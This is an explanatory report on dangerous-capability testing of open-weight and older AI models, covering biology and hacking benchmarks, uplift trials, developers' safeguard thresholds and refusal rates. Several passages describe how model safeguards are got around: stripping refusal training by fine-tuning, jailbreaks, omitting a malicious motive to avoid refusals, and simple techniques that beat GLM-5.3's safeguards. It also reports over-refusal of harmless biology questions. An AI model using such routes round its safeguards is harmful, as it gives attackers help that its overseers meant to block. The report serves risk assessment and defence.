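# Dangerous-capability tests of open-weight and older AI models

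## What do these tests measure, and which models are at issue?

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, or can help a person do it. A tester might ask the model why a virology experiment failed, have it attack a simulated company network, or leave it to work at a computer for hours without guidance. The models are large language models, general-purpose systems that learn from vast amounts of text to answer questions and write programs. When connected to tools, they can also carry out multi-step tasks.

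Much of this testing concerns frontier models, the most capable models available at the time. Sub-frontier models are less capable, often because they are older or smaller. They need separate consideration because many people can use them, sometimes without monitoring.

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, Carter Musheno distinguishes dangerous capabilities from merely impressive ones. He considers a capability dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on some credible path to harm, and which constraints are real depends on the actor. A model that explains uranium enrichment hardly helps an amateur build a weapon, because the amateur has no centrifuges, but a state with a civilian nuclear industry might get more out of the same explanation.

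### Weights, and what happens when anyone can download them

A language model's weights are the numbers, usually many billions of them, that training adjusts and the model uses to turn an input into an output. They are stored in files, and anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes a scale of access to AI models. At one end, a developer keeps a model to itself. Further along, customers use the model through a chat application or an API, a programming interface that passes their requests to the developer's servers. Some developers also let customers train a model further without giving them the weights. All of these are closed models. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models "open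 source", but most developers who publish weights don't release the training data and code.

The difference matters for safety because the developer of a closed model can screen requests and answers with filters, monitor accounts, ban users, fix weaknesses once they are found, and withdraw the model altogether. The filters and monitoring are system-level safeguards that run on the developer's servers, so a downloaded model is protected mainly by refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. A new owner can undo that training cheaply. Some developers release filters alongside the weights, but users can switch them off, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*.

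No one can recall a model's weights after they are released. A hosting site such as Hugging Face or GitHub can delete its copy, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but copies on private machines remain, and the developer cannot see what people do with them. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. The same freedom makes these models useful, because a company can run one without sending its data to anyone and researchers can study its inner workings.

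### Open, old and small models

Open-weight models that trail the frontier are the main concern. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another government testing body, judged that this Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. CAISI put its overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, a closed model that OpenAI released in December 2025. Stronger open-weight models have followed, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2026. AISI reported on that model in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

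Unlike an open-weight model, an older closed model is still under its developer's control, so the developer can add protections later or shut it down. Older closed models matter here largely for comparison. When an open-weight model scores as well as a closed model from the year before, what testers learned about the closed model is a clue to what the open one can do. This is especially useful for trials with people, which take so long that the models tested are often out of date by the time the results appear.

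Small current models are cheap to run. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The smaller one has roughly 20 billion weights and runs on a good laptop. AISI notes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the cost of developing a model of any fixed ability has historically fallen fast, so a small model may now do what only a large one could do a few years ago. Training a small model for a single skill can further narrow its gap with larger models on that skill. AISI found that small open models trained to persuade people could rival larger and more expensive ones, though persuasion is quite different from hacking or virology.

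These categories overlap (gpt-oss-20b is both open and small), and the definition of "frontier" varies by evaluator. CAISI counts a model as frontier if it beats every earlier model from the same country, so a Chinese model can qualify while trailing the best American models.

### What depends on the answer

If only frontier models could give an attacker serious help, the handful of companies that make them could address most of the risk by guarding, delaying or withholding a few products. But if models some way behind the frontier can give the same help, the leading companies' caution only delays attackers, since someone turned away by one company can download another model, or wait until one is available.

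AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders know of or expect a capability and when malicious actors can use it in practice. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI applies the idea to hacking. It estimates that defenders who can use the best closed models have a matter of months to prepare before open-weight models may offer similar ability without the safeguards.

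A release's marginal risk is the danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. An open-weight model that merely equals its predecessors adds very little, which is one argument for judging each release more leniently. But Bengio and colleagues point out that a series of releases can add up to a large increase in risk that nobody decided to accept, even if each step beyond the last is acceptable.

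### Biology, hacking and autonomy

Biology tests measure whether a model supplies knowledge and practical advice that would otherwise take years of training to acquire. A person with that help would still have to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. Several developers added biology safeguards in 2025, after they tested their own models and could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

Cyber tests measure how well a model can find flaws in software and use them to break into systems. A model can in principle do this whole job, since all of it happens on computers. The skill is just as useful to defenders, who want to find the flaws before attackers do.

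Autonomy is the ability to pursue a long task without human help. The main worry is that it could let a model, for example, copy itself onto other machines and keep running there, or greatly speed up AI research. AISI tests models on simplified versions of both tasks.

### From question sets to trials with people

The least realistic tests are question sets. AISI wrote two private ones, in biology and chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experimental design and laboratory technique. Experts with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. A model that outscores them knows the answers or can work them out, but nobody has yet acted on those answers. A high score may also reflect contamination, which means that test questions or answers were in the training data. Testers guard against this by keeping questions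 unpublished, as the company Scale AI did with a 600-question chemistry test it developed with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A low score is somewhat reassuring, because a model that cannot answer questions about a procedure is unlikely to coach anyone through it. But scores also fall when a model refuses to answer or the tester prompts it poorly.

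Single agent tasks require a model to act as an agent, which means using tools, such as a command line or a web browser, in a loop where it acts, receives the result and acts again. The usual cyber task is capture-the-flag, in which the model must break into a prepared program or system and retrieve a secret string. AISI compares open and closed models on 70 short cyber tasks. The 18 easiest suit a technical person with little security experience, and the 8 hardest normally require ten years of it. For autonomy, the non-profit METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person and reports a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time.

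A model that scores high on single tasks cannot always do the whole job those tasks belong to. Models that AISI tested up to October 2025 could look up the genetic sequences needed for a plasmid, a ring of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering, but struggled to design one from start to finish. Low scores are evidence that a model cannot do the larger job alone, but weaker evidence that it could not help a person who can fill in the gaps.

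Long simulations test several skills together. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out an attack of many steps. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and CAISI say a completed run indicates that a model can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, if someone directs it to and gives it a foothold in the network. They claim no more than this because the range has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its builders planted. AISI has since built ranges that address some of these limitations. The one described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) has stronger security controls and no planted route.

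When a model does poorly on a range, AISI cannot tell from the model's progress alone whether it lacks the hacking skill that a particular step requires or is unable to keep a long plan going.

The most realistic design is the uplift trial, which compares people working with a model to people working without one. Even in these trials, the results depend heavily on the task. In one AISI study, non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible set as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). CSIS compares this study with a trial in which 153 people did the laboratory work themselves. Access to mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether participants completed the stages of that work.

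A clear positive result at the laboratory bench would be stronger evidence of danger than any written test can give. A null result is weaker than it looks, since a trial of modest size can miss a moderate effect, and it holds only for the models and the kind of people in the trial. The method itself is unsettled. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, published a first draft of guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), only in November, and is taking comments until February 2027. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's current term for AI.)

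### Who tests, and with what access

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so every tester has complete access to it and can retrain it as an attacker might. Access to closed models depends on what the developer allows.

- AISI has tested more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. Developers give it API access, in some cases before release or with safeguards that differ from the public version's. It often cannot train closed models further.
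- CAISI runs open-weight models on its own servers and reaches closed ones through APIs, with system-level safeguards off when it measures capability. Its agreements with developers are voluntary, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's own page under the name it took in 2026. Its tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 carry the older name.
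- SecureBio, a non-profit biosecurity group, writes and runs tests of hazardous biology. It uses closed models through APIs, sometimes by arrangement with the developer before release.
- METR measures autonomy, on similar terms.
- Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have full access to their own models, including versions without safeguards, but normally only a customer's access to a rival's closed model.

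Testers with complete access to a model's weights do not always make full use of it. When CAISI measured GLM-5.2's capabilities, every model in the comparison kept its refusal training, and CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed. Adversarial fine-tuning is further training meant to make a model better at harmful tasks or more willing to do them. AISI regards it as a crucial part of testing an open-weight model before release, since an attacker could do the same afterwards.

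### Effort, budgets and scoring rules

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to bring out the most the model can do. Even a small omission can lower the score. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics when CAISI left out Z.ai's short instruction about how to lay out the answer. AISI staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around another model, and its success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With AISI's best set-up, a model could also reach a 25% success rate using about 13% of the tokens that an unimproved set-up needed.

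A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of one, and a token budget limits how much a model may read and write in one attempt. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a short cyber task and 100 million for each run through a range. CAISI allowed 1 million on its capture-the-flag tasks, but it gave full weight to tokens the model wrote and much less to tokens it read, so the two institutes' figures are not directly comparable. A model that fails on a small budget may have failed only because it ran out of tokens.

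Attackers decide how much to spend, and cheaper models let them do more runs for the same money. Using the prices that developers advertised in mid-2026, AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run would cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, about 70 DeepSeek runs cost as much as one Opus run.

When a model gets repeated attempts at a task, its score depends on how the tester counts them. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt scores about 20% if the tester reports its average success rate, however many attempts it gets. If the tester counts a task as solved when at least one of five attempts succeeds, the model scores 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, because the chance that all five fail is 0.8^5, or about 33%. If all five attempts must succeed, it scores 0.2^5, or about 0.03%.

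The 67% holds only if the attempts are independent and the model has the same chance on every task. A model that always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the others scores 20% under all three rules, so the average alone is not enough to tell how much repeated attempts would help. The right rule depends on the attack. A hacker who can retry unnoticed and see at once whether an attempt worked needs only one success. The average is a better guide for a novice following laboratory instructions, who may be unable to tell which of five answers is correct and can lose weeks on a wrong one.

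## Which closed models were given safeguards, and do open-weight models have any?

Developers of closed models use test scores to decide whether a new release needs more than the usual protections. Some have committed in advance to adding protections once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability, called a safeguard threshold. Four decisions made between May 2025 and April 2026 are useful points of comparison for the open-weight models that came later.

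### Claude Opus 4 and the biology threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for releases, sorts protections into AI Safety Levels (ASL). Until May 2025 every Claude model ran under ASL-2, which includes refusal training and defences against opportunistic theft of the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the threshold for ASL-3 as the ability to significantly help people with only a basic scientific or technical education acquire, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy also requires ASL-3 when Anthropic has not yet established that a model is sufficiently far below that threshold.

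Most of the tests that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4 were "rule-out" tests. A low score on one shows that a model is below the threshold, but a high score doesn't show that the model has crossed it. "Rule-in" tests, which would show that, are more demanding and typically involve trials with people.

Anthropic ran one small uplift trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the control group an average score of 25%, the Claude Sonnet 4 group 42%, and the Claude Opus 4 group 63%.

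Anthropic concluded that the risk was acceptable if assisted scores were up to 2.8 times unassisted scores, and that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. The ratio for Opus 4 was 2.53, which Anthropic judged too close to 2.8 to rule the danger out. The caution makes sense with groups this small, because the ratio would have been almost 2.9 if the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%. However, every participant made at least one critical error.

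The other results were mixed. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated scores below 50% as reassuring and scores above 80% as a sign that the model had crossed the threshold. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other, though it had five attempts in both cases. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Two earlier Claude models had each beaten them on 18. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists found substantially more risk at some steps towards a weapon, but also mistakes that would have stopped many real attackers.

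Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and left Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. The main new protection was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. They are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, prompts that reliably get past all of a system's defences. Anthropic also reviews conversations afterwards, pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and exempts vetted organisations from some of the blocking. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights, including limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold them.

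### OpenAI's first "High" models

OpenAI's equivalent rulebook is its Preparedness Framework. It rates a model "High" in biology if the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI first applied that label on 17 July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs for a user. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. But its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that a series of small improvements could push a model past it without any one of them looking important.

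The scores fit that description. On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the agent scored below the 42% median of 19 scientists with doctorates. On an unpublished multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge, it beat the 80th-percentile expert's 63% but not the experts' consensus score of 80%. It correctly answered four of SecureBio's ten very hard questions that depend on searching the literature, while OpenAI's earlier o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought the agent could compress days of research into minutes, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

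OpenAI put two automated monitors around the agent. A fast classifier flags biology-related content, and a slower reasoning model then determines whether the user may see the answer. Staff can ban accounts and, in extreme cases, notify the police. In OpenAI's tests, refusal training alone produced a safe answer 88% of the time on difficult prompts from biologists trying to break the model. In August OpenAI gave its GPT-5 reasoning model the same precautionary label.

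On 5 February 2026, OpenAI gave its first "High" label for hacking to the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. To get this label, a model must remove a bottleneck to scaling up cyber operations. It could do so by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model was the first to pass all three of the company's warning tests, which OpenAI considers necessary but not sufficient for a High label.

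- On professional-level capture-the-flag tasks it did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.
- On CVE-Bench, which involves finding and exploiting real flaws in web applications, it scored 90% against 87%.
- It solved 12 of 15 simulated networks, against 8 for its predecessor. One success in 16 attempts was enough to count.

OpenAI had withheld the label from GPT-5.2-Codex because the model was not consistent enough, and the company uses CVE-Bench to measure consistency. But OpenAI ran only 34 challenges, three times each, so a difference of three percentage points is about three attempts. The jump on the simulated networks is much better evidence of a real change.

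An outside security company, Irregular, also tested the model, which completed none of the company's scenarios for long, multi-stage attacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes "High" as "a conservative deployment posture". But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity in a post on X (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI's safeguards against hacking are looser than its biology safeguards because defenders need the same skills as attackers. Logged-in users get the model's full abilities by default. OpenAI monitors their activity, counts strikes against accounts, sends some risky traffic to a weaker model, and asks frequent users of the riskiest functions to verify their identity.

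### Claude Mythos Preview, and access in late 2026

Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, by not offering it generally. In the model's system card, Anthropic attributed this decision to a "large increase in capabilities". Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that about 50 industry partners got access through Project Glasswing, a programme for strengthening cyber defences. The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction, which Anthropic imposed because of the model's hacking ability. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* quotes Anthropic's view that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws.

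CAISI later published its own scores for Mythos Preview. The model scored 57% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38%. But GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released to the public with safeguards, did slightly better than Mythos Preview on difficult capture-the-flag tasks (71% against 66%).

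By late 2026 Anthropic was offering its strongest public model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for hacking and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

Other developers have also kept their precautions. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models respond to risky biology questions, notes that OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as High in both biology and hacking. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for weapons of mass destruction but still added protections.

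### Not ruled out is different from shown

Anthropic's ASL-3 decision and OpenAI's two "High" labels were precautions, taken because the companies could not rule out the danger. Anthropic's tests could no longer show that Opus 4 doesn't help novices get much closer to a working weapon than they would without it. But Anthropic also lacked good evidence that the model does give that much help, so it had not shown that the model was dangerous. It said it would keep evaluating the model and might remove the ASL-3 protections if they proved unnecessary.

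Shortly after the Opus 4 decision, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the biology tests of eight AI companies in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to build biological weapons. Written tests measure little of the manual skill that laboratory work requires, and hardly any of the difficulty of gaining access to a well-equipped laboratory. They still thought Anthropic's precaution was largely justified, because the tests made the danger plausible and no available evidence could rule it out.

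They also noted that in the uplift trial, the level meant to indicate significant additional risk was five times the control group's 25%, or 125%. Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores. If the maximum was 100%, no model could have reached that level.

An open-weight model that matches Opus 4 has therefore reached a level at which Anthropic was unwilling to rely on its ordinary protections, although this does not prove that the model is dangerous. The doubts that led Anthropic to add classifiers apply to the open-weight model too, but it has no such classifiers.

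It is also hard to tell whether a model matches Opus 4. Ho and Berg point out that outsiders rarely know how one company's model would do on another company's private tests. In June 2025, they found no published information about biology testing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek, and the last three release open-weight models.

For hacking, there is less difference between a capability that is "not ruled out" and one that is "shown", because testers can watch a model carry out an attack on a simulated network. The main remaining doubt is how well the simulation represents a defended network.

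### What a downloaded model leaves behind

A downloaded model does not come with the classifiers, the later review of conversations, the strikes or the identity checks, and controls against theft have no purpose once the weights are public.

Protections that a developer adds after release can matter a great deal. Marshall and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in May 2026 and again in July. The share of risky biology questions it refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, and almost all the July refusals came from the service around the model, which had produced none in May. Google could not have done this for copies on other people's computers. (Closed models can get worse in the same way: GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3% over the same period.)

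A company that hosts an open-weight model can add its own filters, but customers can avoid them by switching to another host or running the model themselves. The remaining safeguard is the model's refusal training, which anyone who has the weights can remove.

### How often open-weight models refuse

BioTIER measures how often models refuse before anyone has tampered with them. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts: 398 are requests for information that the researchers think a model should withhold from the general public, and 144 are harmless biology questions that it should answer. Marshall and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models, as a single message with no jailbreak or tools.

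The main score is the average share of the 398 risky prompts that a model refuses. A response counts as a refusal if a filter blocks it, the model declines, or the model gives only generic information instead of what the user asked for. A partial answer with warnings counts as an answer.

| Model | Access | Risky prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 96.4% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 73.4% |
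| gpt-oss-120b | Open-weight | 47.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Open-weight | 37.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 33.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open-weight | 5.6% |

Every open-weight model refused fewer than half of the risky prompts, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest score of all 52 models. Some closed models also refused few prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash refused only about 9 to 12%, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused less often than three of the open-weight models in the table. Claude Opus 4, from the same generation as Sonnet 4, refused just over 90%. Marshall and colleagues attribute such differences within the Claude family to the ASL-3 protections, so the May 2025 decision to apply them appears to have had a large effect on what users could get.

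The comparison between open and closed models is somewhat uneven because the closed models' results include the effect of the filters around them. It fairly describes what an ordinary user encounters, but it is less informative about how well each developer trained the model itself to refuse.

A low score also does not mean that a model gives dangerous help, because BioTIER does not check whether answers are correct or useful. Marshall and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound on access to information. They would let verified scientists ask 149 of the 398 risky questions, since these concern legitimate research that someone could misuse. A strict model can also refuse harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of them, while most models answered more than 98%.

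The results show that one company's refusals are easy to get around. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 risky questions, and adding five other models raised the total only to 388. Someone who gets a refusal from Claude doesn't need a jailbreak if a more permissive model can give the correct answer. However, the model that refuses least may not be the most accurate.

CAISI found a similar pattern for biology when it tested GLM-5.2. It ran the model without added filters, as someone hosting it privately would, and compared it with the public versions of American models. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison. Like BioTIER, CAISI's tests did not score the answers for accuracy.

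Whether GLM-5.2 refused hacking requests depended largely on their wording. It refused most of the 30 requests CAISI wrote with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It still refused most of them when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for working attacks but state no malicious aim. An attacker who leaves out the motive would therefore face few refusals, even without modifying the model.

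Keeping dangerous material out of a model's training data would be a more durable protection. AISI, working with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, removed harmful content from one model's training data. This was more than ten times as effective at resisting adversarial fine-tuning as defences added after training, and it did not significantly reduce the model's general performance. Filtering the vast quantities of web text used to train a large model is expensive, and filters make mistakes. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have all reported looking into this approach, but AISI notes that little is public about their methods or how well they work.

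## How well do open-weight models do on single hacking tasks?

In mid-2026, the best open-weight models solved self-contained hacking puzzles about as well as closed models from a few months earlier. They did much worse when they had to turn a real browser flaw into a complete attack. By autumn, GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model from Z.ai, could do that too.

### AISI's 70 short tasks

AISI's short tasks cover finding and exploiting flaws, attacking web applications, breaking cryptography, and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen are for technical non-experts, 25 for apprentices with one to three years in the field, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years, and 8 for experts. Each model gets five attempts at each task, and AISI reports the average success rate.

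In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) ranked V4-Pro slightly lower based on the same results, between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

Within months, an open-weight model had therefore matched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated "High" for hacking, on these tasks. But GPT-5.3-Codex had outperformed its predecessor mainly on simulated networks, not on short tasks like these.

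The match is also rough at the expert level because that level has only eight tasks, so reliably solving one more task raises a model's score by 12.5 percentage points.

The token budget doesn't seem to explain the result. AISI repeated the comparison on its full suite of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, 20 times the usual limit for one attempt, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, usually in reverse engineering, but too rarely to interfere with the testing. AISI did no special elicitation for the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

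These tasks are less useful for measuring how far open-weight models are behind the best closed models. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have saturated AISI's test suite, meaning they solve so much of it that their scores no longer show how much better they are than other models.

### CAISI's harder puzzles

CAISI's CTF-Archive-Diamond leaves strong models more room to improve. It has 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges from a cybersecurity platform developed by Arizona State University, and a model's score is the percentage it solves. CAISI (2026) published results for DeepSeek V4-Pro in May and added GLM-5.2 and two more closed models in July.

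| Model | Access | Challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed, restricted | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 46% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open-weight | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Closed, small | 32% |

GLM-5.2 solved a little over half as many challenges as GPT-5.5. It scored seven points below Opus 4.6, but this gap is less certain because the standard error of GLM-5.2's score alone is about three points. After combining several cyber tests, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 to be similar, which agrees with AISI's finding on different tasks. CAISI also checked that its servers were not lowering GLM-5.2's scores by reproducing the results Z.ai had published on a science test and a mathematics test.

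V4-Pro's 32% is partly an estimate. CAISI ran the model on some of the challenges and predicted the rest with item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and takes the chance of success to be 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and it rises with ability. CAISI fits these values to the results it has, then uses them to estimate the missing ones. This works less well for a model with unusual strengths and weaknesses, because the method assumes that roughly the same tasks are hard for all models.

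Even allowing for some error, V4-Pro did worse here than its developer's figures suggest. DeepSeek's own tests put it roughly level with Opus 4.6, which solved 46%. On CAISI's test it only matched GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap model from OpenAI. An attacker could therefore get this level of skill cheaply without an open-weight model, although OpenAI can monitor and ban GPT-5.4 mini users.

CAISI has changed its tests as models have improved. It now treats two cyber tests, Cybench and CVE-Bench, as historical, but still includes their results when it charts progress over time. Its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models describes both tests.

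### From a published fix to a working attack

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses real flaws, unlike capture-the-flag challenges, which people design to be solvable. Each of its 41 tasks is built around a flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly code in Chrome. All the flaws date from 2024 or later and have fixes. V8 is a hard target, and Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a complete attack using one of these flaws.

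The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8, a short description of the flaw, and the fix. It can edit, rebuild and debug the program. It submits its attack as a file to an automatic grader, which returns only a list of the milestones reached. The model can submit any number of times within 300 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and one use of a tool.

The 16 milestones fall into five stages. The table below gives Lee and Brumley's results from May 2026. It shows, for each stage, on how many of the 41 flaws a model reached at least one milestone in any of three runs. GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 are open-weight models.

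| Stage | Milestones | GLM 5.1 | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the faulty code | 2 | 38 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Trigger the flaw, for example with a crash | 3 | 13 | 16 | 27 | 37 |
| Gain some control over V8's own memory | 4 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 35 |
| Get past the barrier around that memory | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| Take control of the program | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 |

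The fix shows where the faulty code is, and almost every model could run that code. The open-weight models usually got no further than causing a crash. The last milestone is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code they choose. Mythos Preview reached it on 18 flaws. GPT-5.5 reached it on one, and only when Lee and Brumley ran the model through Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

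Lee and Brumley don't think a bigger budget would have changed the results much, since models often got stuck with plenty of turns left. Adding automatic reminders during the run helped Kimi K2.6, which gained some control over V8's memory on three flaws instead of none, but cut the number for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 16 to 8.

Models can't easily pass this test by cheating or by remembering a published attack, because the grader changes secret values and memory positions between rounds, and an attack must work in all three rounds. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that relied on a fixed memory address, and none earned credit for it.

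In July, UK AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench to test Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI had released through its own service but not yet as downloadable weights. Moonshot has since published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, while the best American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

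CAISI scores a model by the share of all available milestones it reaches, so Kimi K3's 32% doesn't mean that it broke into a third of its targets. If all 16 milestones applied to every flaw, a model that triggered each flaw perfectly but got no further would reach 5 of the 16, or 31%. The other 11 milestones account for much of the difficulty and most of the danger.

Two weeks earlier, CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on the same test, three points lower. CAISI doesn't explain the difference in either account. The standard error of the earlier score was 0.9 points, so chance could explain the difference, but not especially well. A change in the set-up could easily have caused it, given how much the reminders affected some models in Lee and Brumley's tests. Three points amount to about 20 of the 656 milestones. That is small compared with the gap to the best closed models, but it is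 more than a third of the apparent gap between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in the later test. Comparing the old GLM-5.2 score with the new Kimi K3 score would therefore exaggerate Kimi K3's lead.

ExploitBench leaves out some of an attacker's work. Someone else has already found the flaw, and the model knows exactly which version of V8 it is attacking. A criminal would also need an attack that works on machines whose versions and memory layout are uncertain, and then harmful software to run. Lee and Brumley warn against treating the scores as success rates for real attacks.

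### GLM-5.3 and Firefox

The July results soon went out of date. Developers of open-source programs often publish the fix for a security flaw before the update reaches users. During this "patch gap", an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Jaeho Lee (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could do this with the Firefox browser. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the model worked autonomously in a controlled test and that Firefox has more than 200 million users.

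As in ExploitBench, the model starts from a fix and must produce an attack on a browser. Kimi K3 completed no attacks of this kind in July, so GLM-5.3's success is a substantial change in what people can do with a downloaded model. It's hard to tell how much of the change came from the model itself, because GLM-5.3's test used a different browser and may have involved far more effort. GLM 5.1 cost about $6.50 per ExploitBench run, a tiny fraction of what Epoch AI spent on each Firefox attack.

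Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found in tests that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was good at building complete attacks by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that rivals' models are dangerous, but its assessment of the model's ability fits Epoch AI's result. CAISI, too, rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September.

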